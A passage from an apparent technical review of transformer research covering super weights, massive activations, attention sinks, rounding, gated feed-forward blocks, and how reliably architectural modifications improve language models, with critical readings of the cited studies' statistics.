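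Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, so without it the later layers receive inputs unlike any they had in training. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage to Pythia, but GPT-2 kept most of its predictions. GPT-2 was generally more robust, perhaps because OpenAI trained it with dropout, or because its layers are smaller. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

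*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an earlier test in which deleting any layer except the first raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so a model that always gives that token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

### Deleting one weight

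Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found the opposite kind of case in Llama-7B, an early Meta model with about seven billion weights. They set a single weight in one of the first layers to zero. For comparison, they left that weight alone and zeroed 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger than the first:

| Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
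|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Without the one weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Without the 7,000 others | 6.08 | 69.2% |

The 35.1% overstates the damaged model's ability, because most of the tests are multiple-choice and guessing gets a fair score. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage itself, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. The damaged model's probabilities had generally shifted towards very common words and punctuation.

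Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight. Most of the models they examined had three or fewer, and the highest count was six. Slightly enlarging the super weights improved average accuracy by a tiny amount.

### The contrast in newer models

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion in ten models. Five collapsed, including Llama-3-8B, whose accuracy on easy science questions fell from 80.8% to 25.1%, about what guessing among four options would give. The other five, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, hardly changed.

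Their experiment doesn't justify their conclusion that the effect isn't universal. In the models that collapsed, they deleted weights that Yu and colleagues had located by looking for spikes in activations. In the other five, they deleted the two largest weights of the relevant type. Yu and colleagues had already shown that a weight can be larger than the super weight and still be dispensable, so those five models may have super weights that they didn't delete.

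The same researchers also trained only the large weights of OLMo-1B, an open model, keeping the others fixed. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they did this only once. Most of the large weights can't be super weights in the original sense, because the researchers selected thousands of them by size. Still, a model's dependence on a weight is evidently a bad reason to adjust that weight alone.

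Many recent models are mixtures of experts, where each expert is one of a layer's many small feed-forward blocks. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a handful of experts that matter far more than the rest:

| Model and test | Intact | Critical experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (3 of 6,144 experts), average of nine tests | 70.2% | 55.0% | 70.4% |
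| Qwen3-30B-A3B, school mathematics | 89.6% | 42.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (10 of 15,677 experts), 2024 competition mathematics | 79.3% | 0% | 77.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 could no longer solve any competition problem, even though its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. Errors that look small on each token may accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, so a test of next-token prediction can badly understate the harm.

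A single expert still has millions of weights. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) changed individual weights in several mixture-of-experts models. Only Qwen3 stopped writing coherent text, and the weights responsible were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. The test used a sample of only 570 benchmark questions, and the search left some activation spikes unexplained, so it may have missed critical weights in the other models.

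### From one weight to an attention sink

The super weight in Llama-7B connects neuron 7,003 to entry 3,968 of the residual stream. The feed-forward block adds to that entry a sum over all its neurons:

change in entry 3,968 = Σₖ Wₖ aₖ

where aₖ is the activation of neuron k and Wₖ is the weight from that neuron to the entry. If neuron 7,003 had an activation of 500 and the weight were 2, their product would be 1,000, and the thousands of other terms would hardly matter. Later blocks add to the stream without erasing it, so the value persists through the rest of the network. In Llama-7B, deleting the super weight made this value 75% smaller.

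Researchers call such a value a massive activation. Sun and colleagues (2024), who described the phenomenon, required a size above 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) points out that these thresholds exclude small models with the same pattern. The largest activation is about 83 times the median in the smallest Pythia model and 3,200 times in the largest. Massive activations usually occur at the first token or at punctuation, in the same few entries of the stream whatever the text is about.

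They are closely associated with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention regardless of the text. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head that attends to repeated names must still put its attention somewhere when the text contains no names. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it.

A massive activation makes its token easy for attention heads to recognise. Suppose 4,095 entries of the token's residual stream have size 1 and one entry has size 1,000. The root mean square is about 15.7, so if we ignore the normalization layer's trained weights, normalization turns the large entry into about 64 and the others into about 0.06. The token's key then depends almost entirely on one column of the key matrix, so it is nearly the same for every text, and heads can learn queries that match it. The value vector at an attention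 sink is typically small, so a head that attends there adds very little to the stream.

This account explains how one weight can matter more than a layer. A middle layer supplies one update among many, but heads throughout the later layers rely on the extreme value to direct their attention when they have nothing to add. When Su and colleagues removed the three critical experts from Qwen3, the massive activations disappeared and the attention sinks collapsed. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues cite evidence that replacing massive activations with their average values can preserve a model's performance, whereas removing them can make it fail, as expected if the network uses them as constants.

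Losing the massive activation only partly explains the damage in Llama-7B. After Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight, restoring the massive activation by hand raised average accuracy from 35% to 50%, which they describe as recovering about 42% of the loss. The true recovery may be smaller, because two of the seven accuracies after the repair match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Perplexity fell only from 1,211 to 721, which recovers about a tenth of the damage on a logarithmic scale. The super weight also contributes to the same entry at every other token, and the repair didn't restore those contributions.

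Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that extreme values have a broader role, rescaling everything else through normalization.

### How massive activations arise and grow

Massive activations are absent when training starts. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median as nine Pythia models trained. In the first and last few layers, the ratio typically peaked early and then declined. In the middle layers, it usually kept rising, roughly logarithmically, until training ended. One formula with five adjustable numbers fitted both kinds of curve closely, but it doesn't explain them.

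In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) looked for causes by studying released Pythia checkpoints and running training experiments on a model of about 51 million weights.

Which entries become massive depends partly on chance. At the sink token in Pythia-410m, the three largest entries were numbers 357, 130 and 966 under one random seed, 110, 345 and 27 under a second, and 424, 584 and 216 under a third. In the run that McClendon and colleagues followed most closely, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. It is odd that single entries stand out at all, because one can rotate the stream without affecting the output. They cite earlier work that attributes this to the optimizer, Adam, which scales each weight's updates separately.

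A large value at the sink may be useful mainly during training. Because many later tokens attend to the sink, it accumulates gradients (error signals) from all of them. Normalization divides those gradients by the token's overall size, so a larger token receives smaller gradients. McClendon and colleagues removed large entries one at a time and found that the gradient multiplied by the token's size stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. What mattered was therefore the size of the whole token, which changed by only about 5% when they removed the massive activation, because other entries were also large.

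Growth stops when weight decay balances it. The weights that write to an entry grow as long as

G > λ

where G is the push from training, as a fraction of the weights' current size, and λ is the decay coefficient. The raw push is far too weak, at about 0.0001 compared with a decay of 0.01 in Pythia. But the optimizer divides each gradient by its usual size, which greatly amplifies a small, steady push. In the 51-million-weight model, the massive activation's peak size varied roughly as 1/√λ, so quadrupling the decay would about halve the peak. When the researchers switched decay off near the peak, the median activation kept rising, and with decay on, it fell. The massive activation itself was noisier, and with a constant learning rate it levelled off instead of falling.

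Late in training, the sink token's squared length becomes concentrated in fewer large entries. In Pythia-410m, the top three entries' share rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08. A model that comes to rely on a single entry could plausibly be much more fragile. McClendon and colleagues don't know why some large entries survive and others fade.

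They also removed the massive activation from the small model and resumed training, and the activation returned. So a finished model can depend heavily on a part that further training would replace if it were removed. Deleting a super weight from Llama-7B measures how much the model depends on that weight after training has adjusted all the others with it in place. It can't show what the model would have learned if the weight had been zero from the beginning.

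Removing a feature from a trained model and suppressing it during training can give opposite answers about whether another feature depends on it. In Qwen3, removing the source of the massive activations destroyed the attention sinks. But McClendon and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which weakening the gradients flowing through attention during training suppressed the massive activations, yet attention sinks still formed.

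### Rounding a model with extreme values

Developers often store a model's numbers in 8 bits or fewer so that it needs less memory. The simplest method rounds every number to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels. Yu and colleagues use the spacing

Δ = (largest − smallest) / (2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1)

where N is the number of bits. If a token's activations lie between −1 and 1, then 8 bits give a spacing of about 0.016. Add one activation of 1,000 and the spacing grows to 7.9. Every ordinary activation is then closest to the lowest level, so all of them become −1. The extreme value comes through rounding intact, and the information in all the others is lost.

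To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues replaced the extreme activation with the median before rounding and put it back afterwards in 16 bits:

| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | OLMo-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 7.51 | 5.25 |
| 8 bits, plain rounding | 8.70 | 5.32 |
| 8 bits, extreme value kept in 16 bits | 7.80 | 5.31 |

Protecting that one value undid about three quarters of the damage in OLMo-7B but only about a seventh in Mistral-7B, where plain rounding had done little harm. Yu and colleagues suspect that Mistral's normalization weights shrink the extreme value before rounding. If so, a massive activation in the stream isn't enough to predict damage from rounding, which depends on how large the value still is when the software rounds it. Apple, where most of the researchers worked, suggests protecting the value this way when running models on phones.

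## Changing the architecture and training again

To find out what a network would have learned without a particular part, researchers change the design, train a new model from scratch and compare it with an unchanged one. Developers run such comparisons all the time to improve their models. They have found many designs that work better, but they rarely know why.

The feed-forward block in Llama is a good example. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared the ordinary block with several gated ones, in which two versions of the input multiply each other:

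ordinary: ReLU(xW) W₂

GLU: (σ(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

SwiGLU: (SiLU(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

Here x is the stream, W, V and W₂ are matrices of weights, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), always lies between 0 and 1, while SiLU(z) = zσ(z) has no upper limit. A gated block has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer reduced the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights the same. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of text. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better:

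| Block | Loss after 65,536 steps (spread over four runs) | Loss after 524,288 steps (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 |
| GLU | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 |
| Gate with no curve, xW ⊗ xV | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |

SwiGLU's advantage over ReLU is several times the spread between runs, so it is probably real. Oddly, the sigmoid gate did worse than a gate with no activation function. Shazeer credited the results to "divine benevolence" and offered no explanation for them.

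### Which gains are real

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested many changes that had reportedly improved the transformer. Under shared conditions, most didn't meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did help were either minor changes or came from the codebase the researchers were using. They suspected that gains depend heavily on implementation details.

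Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained 20 models, a Llama-style baseline with 1.2 billion weights and 19 modified versions of it. They trained each model on 23 billion tokens with the same settings, without tuning for individual designs, and scored it by its average accuracy on 12 tests.

To learn how much scores vary by chance, they trained the baseline with three seeds. It scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, which gives an average of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.208 points. They then expressed each modification's score as

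z = (score − 48.29) / 0.208

If a modification has no effect, z should fall outside the range from −2 to 2 about one time in twenty. With 19 modifications, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 62%. The researchers therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19. Some of the results were:

| Modification | What it does | Score | z |
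|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Subtracts 1/n from each attention weight (n is the number of tokens) and sets negative results to zero | 49.22% | +4.47 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes the stream after each feed-forward block instead of before it | 48.96% | +3.19 |
| Squared ReLU | Replaces SwiGLU with an ungated block | 48.78% | +2.36 |
| GEGLU | Replaces SiLU with GELU in the gate | 48.34% | +0.20 |
| Sigmoid attention | Replaces softmax with a sigmoid | 32.17% | −77.68 |

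Before the correction, six modifications seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. After the correction, only two gains, Softpick and HybridNorm, and five losses remained.

One or both of these gains may still be due to chance. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the z-scores are calculated as if it were exact. A t-test that allows for this gives HybridNorm's single run a p-value of about 0.11, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Softpick has better support because Zhao and colleagues trained it three times. Its p-value is 0.0053, but multiplying by 19 to correct for multiple comparisons raises that to about 0.10. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the seeds changed the order of the training data. If they didn't, the three runs understate the normal variation.

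The researchers next trained the baseline and 12 of the modifications at 3 billion weights. HybridNorm failed under all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of 44,000. The seven promising modifications they tried, including Softpick, all finished 0.9 to 1.7 points above the baseline. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all seven were compared with the same baseline run, and an unlucky run would make them all look good. Their ranking also changed considerably, with Softpick falling from first to sixth.

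### Why the place of normalization might matter

Zhao and colleagues attribute HybridNorm's failure to activations whose variance grows with depth, a known weakness of normalizing after a block. But the gradients they recorded before the collapse were no larger than the baseline's. Their diagnosis rests mainly on earlier failures of similar designs.

Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, has a different explanation for why the placement matters. When an error signal travels back through a network of L blocks, it goes through the product

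(I + J_L) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁)

where J is the effect of a block and I is the effect of the stream that bypasses it. The blocks tend to preserve some directions better than others, so a signal that goes through many blocks ends up concentrated in a few directions. Suppose each block multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.5. After ten blocks with no bypass, the second direction has 0.1% of the strength of the first. With the bypass, the factors are 2 and 1.5, and 6% remains. If each block contributes only a tenth as much, the factors are 1.1 and 1.05, and 63% remains.

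Normalizing before each block lets the stream grow with depth, so later blocks contribute relatively less and the loss of directions levels off. If normalization comes after each block instead, their relative contribution stays constant and the loss continues. This might explain why HybridNorm worked with 24 layers but failed with 28, although the larger model was also wider. Everett mostly studied untrained networks without attention, and used image classification to test which of them could be trained, so this explanation is untested for HybridNorm.

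### A small rise in loss and a large drop in ability

The model with sigmoid attention ended training with a loss of 2.547, only 2.3% above the baseline's 2.489, but its average score was 16 points lower. On LAMBADA, which tests last-word prediction, accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model could no longer concentrate its attention on one earlier word.

The formula they used makes this plausible:

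attention weight = σ(score) / n

Dividing sigmoid scores by n, the number of tokens, means that no token in a 1,024-token text can get a weight above 1/1,024, however well it matches. Softmax can give a single token nearly all the weight. A sigmoid head could make up for this limit only by copying much larger values. The failure may therefore be due more to dividing by n than to using sigmoids.

Their explanation is incomplete in any case. They report drops of 3 to 8 points on the other 11 tests. Even if all 11 had dropped by 8 points, the average would have fallen by only about 11 points, so either some drops were larger or one of the figures is wrong.

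### Why a gated block might learn faster

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, offer a mathematical reason why gated blocks beat ungated ones. A training step that corrects the output for one input also shifts the output for others. They describe this with a matrix K, whose entry for two inputs measures how strongly training on one affects the other. In a simple network with two layers, gating changes the matrix to approximately

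K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ × (xᵢ · xⱼ) / d

where d is the number of entries in each input. The second factor is near 1 for an input paired with itself and smaller for two inputs that differ, so gating makes it easier to correct one output without disturbing another.

For two inputs with a similarity of 0.5, K might be 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Gating reduces the 0.5 to 0.25. The condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, falls from 1.5/0.5 = 3 to 1.25/0.75 = 1.67. A standard bound says that after t steps the training loss is at most

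(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × starting loss

After five steps, this guarantees that at most 13% of the starting loss remains without the gate, and at most 1% with it. In experiments that included GPT-2, Lyu and colleagues found that gating sped up training but hardly changed the gap between performance on training data and new data.

The proof assumes that the network stays close to its random starting weights, which may not be true of a large language model. It also does not explain why SwiGLU performs better than the sigmoid gate, since both blocks multiply two versions of the input.

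### Extreme values and rescaling

Qiu and colleagues do have an explanation for that, and it is the most fully tested account of an architectural change discussed here. They argue that models use extreme values to turn the rest of a vector up or down, and that SwiGLU is better at producing such values. If both factors in a neuron have the same size z, the results are:

| z | GLU, z × σ(z) | SwiGLU, z × SiLU(z) |
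|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 24.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 900 |

The rescaling happens in the normalization that follows. If a stream has four entries, (1, 1, 1, 9), RMSNorm divides them by their root mean square, 4.58, which gives (0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 1.96). If the last entry had also been 1, the first three would have stayed at 1, so the extreme value reduces them to about a fifth of what they would have been. RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by a trained weight. If the weight for the last entry is 0.006, that entry shrinks to about 0.01 and has almost no direct effect on the next block.

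In general, the root mean square of the normalized vector is at most

λ √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

where λ is the largest trained weight, r is the extreme entry's share of the stream's length, and ε is the ratio of that entry's weight to λ. The bound falls as the extreme entry grows, so a network can control the strength of a block's input by changing one number.

Attention sinks can do the same for a head, because attention given to a sink adds almost nothing to the head's output.

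The trained weights fit this account. In one model with 24.6 billion weights, entry 304 of the stream was large at nearly every token. Most of the normalization weights were close to 1, but the one for entry 304 was as low as 0.004. When the researchers added a trainable weight for each entry before normalization, the model learned to multiply entry 1,326 by 7.19 before normalization and by 0.06 afterward. That would make little sense if the entry served to carry information to the next block.

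The researchers then changed the architecture and retrained models with 2 billion weights on 120 billion tokens of text. In gated attention, a learned gate scales the attention block's output, so the model can reduce that output without an attention sink. GatedNorm adds a similar gate after each normalization.

| Design | Compared with | Largest activation | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
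| Baseline, with SwiGLU | | 6,000 | 1.964 | |
| Activations capped at 100 | Baseline | | Training diverged | |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | Baseline | 1,000 | 1.970 | +0.006 |
| Sigmoid GLU | Baseline | 1,300 | 1.975 | +0.011 |
| Gated attention | Baseline | 2,800 | 1.957 | −0.007 |
| Gated attention, capped at 10 | Gated attention | 10 | 1.960 | +0.003 |
| Gated attention, sigmoid GLU | Gated attention | 800 | 1.955 | −0.002 |
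| Gated attention, GatedNorm | Gated attention | 430 | 1.951 | −0.006 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm, sigmoid GLU | Gated attention, GatedNorm | 280 | 1.948 | −0.003 |

Capping alone would be weak evidence, because a cap normally also blocks the gradient through the capped entry, which may itself disrupt training. The results with gates are more convincing, because they match what we would expect if models need extreme values for rescaling. When a gate gives the model another way to rescale, the model tolerates a much lower cap, and the sigmoid GLU loses its disadvantage.

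In another experiment, a version of GatedNorm with one gate value for the whole vector removed persistent large entries about as well as the version with a separate value for each entry. This is expected if the gate replaces the extreme value, which also rescales all the other entries equally. But the single-value version had roughly the same loss as the model without GatedNorm. The improvement in loss from GatedNorm therefore seems to come from scaling entries separately, which an extreme value can't do, so this improvement doesn't by itself support the rescaling account.

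Qiu and colleagues don't mention repeating any of these runs with other seeds. The divergence at a cap of 100 is too large to be noise, though it could still be one unlucky run. The differences of 0.002 and 0.003 are much harder to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline on two kinds of hardware with the same code and data, the losses differed by 0.015. Noise can also be far smaller than that, so Qiu's differences may still be real. The sigmoid GLU did slightly better than SwiGLU in all three comparisons that included gated attention, but this is only modest evidence of a real difference.

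The gains also lack independent support. Zhao and colleagues tested gated attention together with QK-Norm, which normalizes queries and keys, and found no significant gain (z = 1.23). The combination scored 48.55%, slightly below QK-Norm alone at 48.82%. They used a smaller model, less text and a different measure, so their result doesn't directly contradict the reported gains.

Softpick fits the rescaling account better. If a head's attention is spread evenly, Softpick reduces every weight to zero, so the head can output zero without a sink. But no account here explains why models need rescaling, and Qiu and colleagues say they didn't investigate this.

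### Recalling an earlier token

Researchers have had another success with a larger architectural change, replacing attention altogether. *Zoology* (2023) compares 17 models that use either attention or gated convolutions. A convolution mixes each token with earlier ones using weights that depend on their distance and are fixed by training, whereas attention weights tokens by their content. The best convolutional designs were up to 2.1 perplexity points worse than attention.

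The researchers traced 82% of this gap to associative recall, the ability to recall something from earlier in the text. An attention model with 70 million weights did better at this on real text than a convolutional model with 1.4 billion. In a simplified version of the task, a model might read "A 4 B 3 C 6 B" and have to answer "3". The distance between the two Bs changes from text to text, which is hard for a method based on fixed distances to handle. Adding sparse attention that depends on the input closed 97.4% of the gap between the architectures. This result is more persuasive than the 82% because the researchers got it by supplying the missing ability and retraining.

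*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) looks inside transformers and state-space models, a group of recurrent designs that includes Mamba. Using causal interventions, the researchers found that transformers solve the task by induction, a method with two steps:

1. At "3", the model records that the preceding token was "B".
2. At the second "B", it looks for a token with that record and copies it.

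Most of the state-space models instead seemed to connect the pair only at the end, in a single layer. Two of them, H3 and Hyena, failed the task. Mamba almost matched the transformers, and the interventions showed that this was because it also uses induction. It does so through a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, and not through its state-space component, which someone comparing only the scores might have credited.

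Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025) uses synthetic tasks to study a related addition, called Canon layers. A Canon layer adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of the vectors of a few tokens just before it. This could supply the first step of induction directly, in any architecture. Each synthetic task can isolate one skill, so a researcher can see effects of a component that an average over ordinary text would hide. But the isolated skill may matter little in ordinary text, which makes the 82% figure from real text useful.

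### Why explanations like these are rare

Recall was an unusually good target for explanation because the difference between architectures was large and mostly due to one ability. Most modifications have effects close in size to the variation between random seeds, so a researcher may end up explaining a difference that arose by chance.

Modifications also affect one another. Qiu and colleagues' results give four combinations:

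| Loss | SwiGLU | Sigmoid GLU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1.964 | 1.975 |
| Gated attention | 1.957 | 1.955 |

The sigmoid alone adds 0.011 to the loss, and the gate alone subtracts 0.007. If these effects simply added up, the model with both changes would have a loss of 1.968, but its loss was 1.955. The sigmoid therefore looks harmful if tested only with ordinary attention, and harmless or slightly helpful if tested only with gated attention.

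In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this on a larger set of changes. They expressed each improvement as the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to reach a given loss. Starting from an LSTM, an older recurrent design, the factors for the separate changes multiplied to 21.7, but making the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9. This may be because two changes can fix the same problem, so the second helps less. Testing every combination is impractical, because even 19 modifications have 171 pairs and more than half a million combinations.

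The size of an effect can also depend on how much computation is used to train a model. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach one loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The direction of an effect can change too. Squared ReLU slightly outperformed SwiGLU in Zhao and colleagues' trial, but SwiGLU did better in *Training nGPT* (2026), which uses a transformer that keeps its vectors at a fixed length. SwiGLU's advantage there grew with model size, reaching 1% of the training loss. The researchers estimate that this could make training 20–25% faster.

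Implementation details can matter just as much. Hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, lowered the score by 2 points in Zhao and colleagues' trial. But the researchers had left out part of the original design because their code couldn't accommodate it, so a mechanism that explains why their version failed might not apply to the original.

The hardest problem is that the rest of the network adapts during training. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, show this with a gate called MemGLU. SiLU keeps rising as its input grows, but MemGLU's curve peaks at an input of about 0.88 and then falls back towards zero:

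MemGLU(z) = c × tanh(z) / cosh(z)

They trained small models with each gate, in pairs that shared the same starting weights and data order. Averaged over three seeds, MemGLU's loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million weights and 0.12% higher at 30 million. Training without the high end of SiLU's curve therefore seems to make little difference to the loss. But removing it from the SwiGLU models after training raised the loss by 0.40 in the smaller models and 0.96 in the larger ones.

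Both results are correct because they concern different questions. The finished SwiGLU model had learned to rely on large gate inputs, while the MemGLU model had learned to work without relying on them. In the 30-million-weight models, inputs above 0.88 accounted for 55% of the squared size of the gated products with SwiGLU but only 9% with MemGLU, although such inputs were almost as common with MemGLU. Designers therefore can't use an ablation to decide whether to include a part, nor can interpretability researchers find out what a part does in an existing model by retraining without it.

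These results also cast some doubt on the claim that SwiGLU performs better because it can produce extreme values, since MemGLU's gate can't exceed c/2. But the models were tiny, and larger ones may need such values more. The choice of c also had a large effect. At 9 million weights, Ge and colleagues tried c = 1 as well as a value chosen to match SwiGLU's typical output at the start of training. With c = 1, the loss was 0.52% lower than SwiGLU's, nearly five times the advantage of the matched version. A study that tried only one value of c could easily have attributed an effect of the curve's scale to its shape.

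Retraining can also hide a change of mechanism. When the researchers removed the short convolutions from Mamba and retrained it on a harder recall task, it could learn induction in a way that resembled attention. A developer looking only at the scores might conclude that the convolutions had no role, although the original model used them.

### Average loss and particular answers

Even a correct explanation of a change in loss may not predict how any particular answer will change. A rise of 0.002 could mean that the probability of every correct token fell by 0.2%, which nobody would notice, or that for one token in 500 it fell from 90% to 33%, which would often change the output. We can predict from Qiu and colleagues' account that adding gates will shrink the extreme values and that the sigmoid GLU will then catch up with SwiGLU, but not which sentences the new model will continue differently.

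The work on recall gets closer, because it predicts that a convolutional model will do worse specifically where the next token depends on a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. Researchers can identify such places in advance and check each one. But it doesn't predict which wrong token the model will choose.

Changing the seed alone also changes many answers, as the retrained Pythia models showed, so a single pair of models can't show that the architecture was responsible. Suppose a developer replaces SwiGLU with a sigmoid GLU, and the new model says that the animal that spins webs has six legs. To attribute the error to the new block, she would have to train each design several times with different seeds. If nine of ten SwiGLU models answered "8" and only two of ten sigmoid models did, she would have a real difference to explain. She could then use patching to look for the step at which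 the two groups diverge, though the models within each group might not share a circuit.
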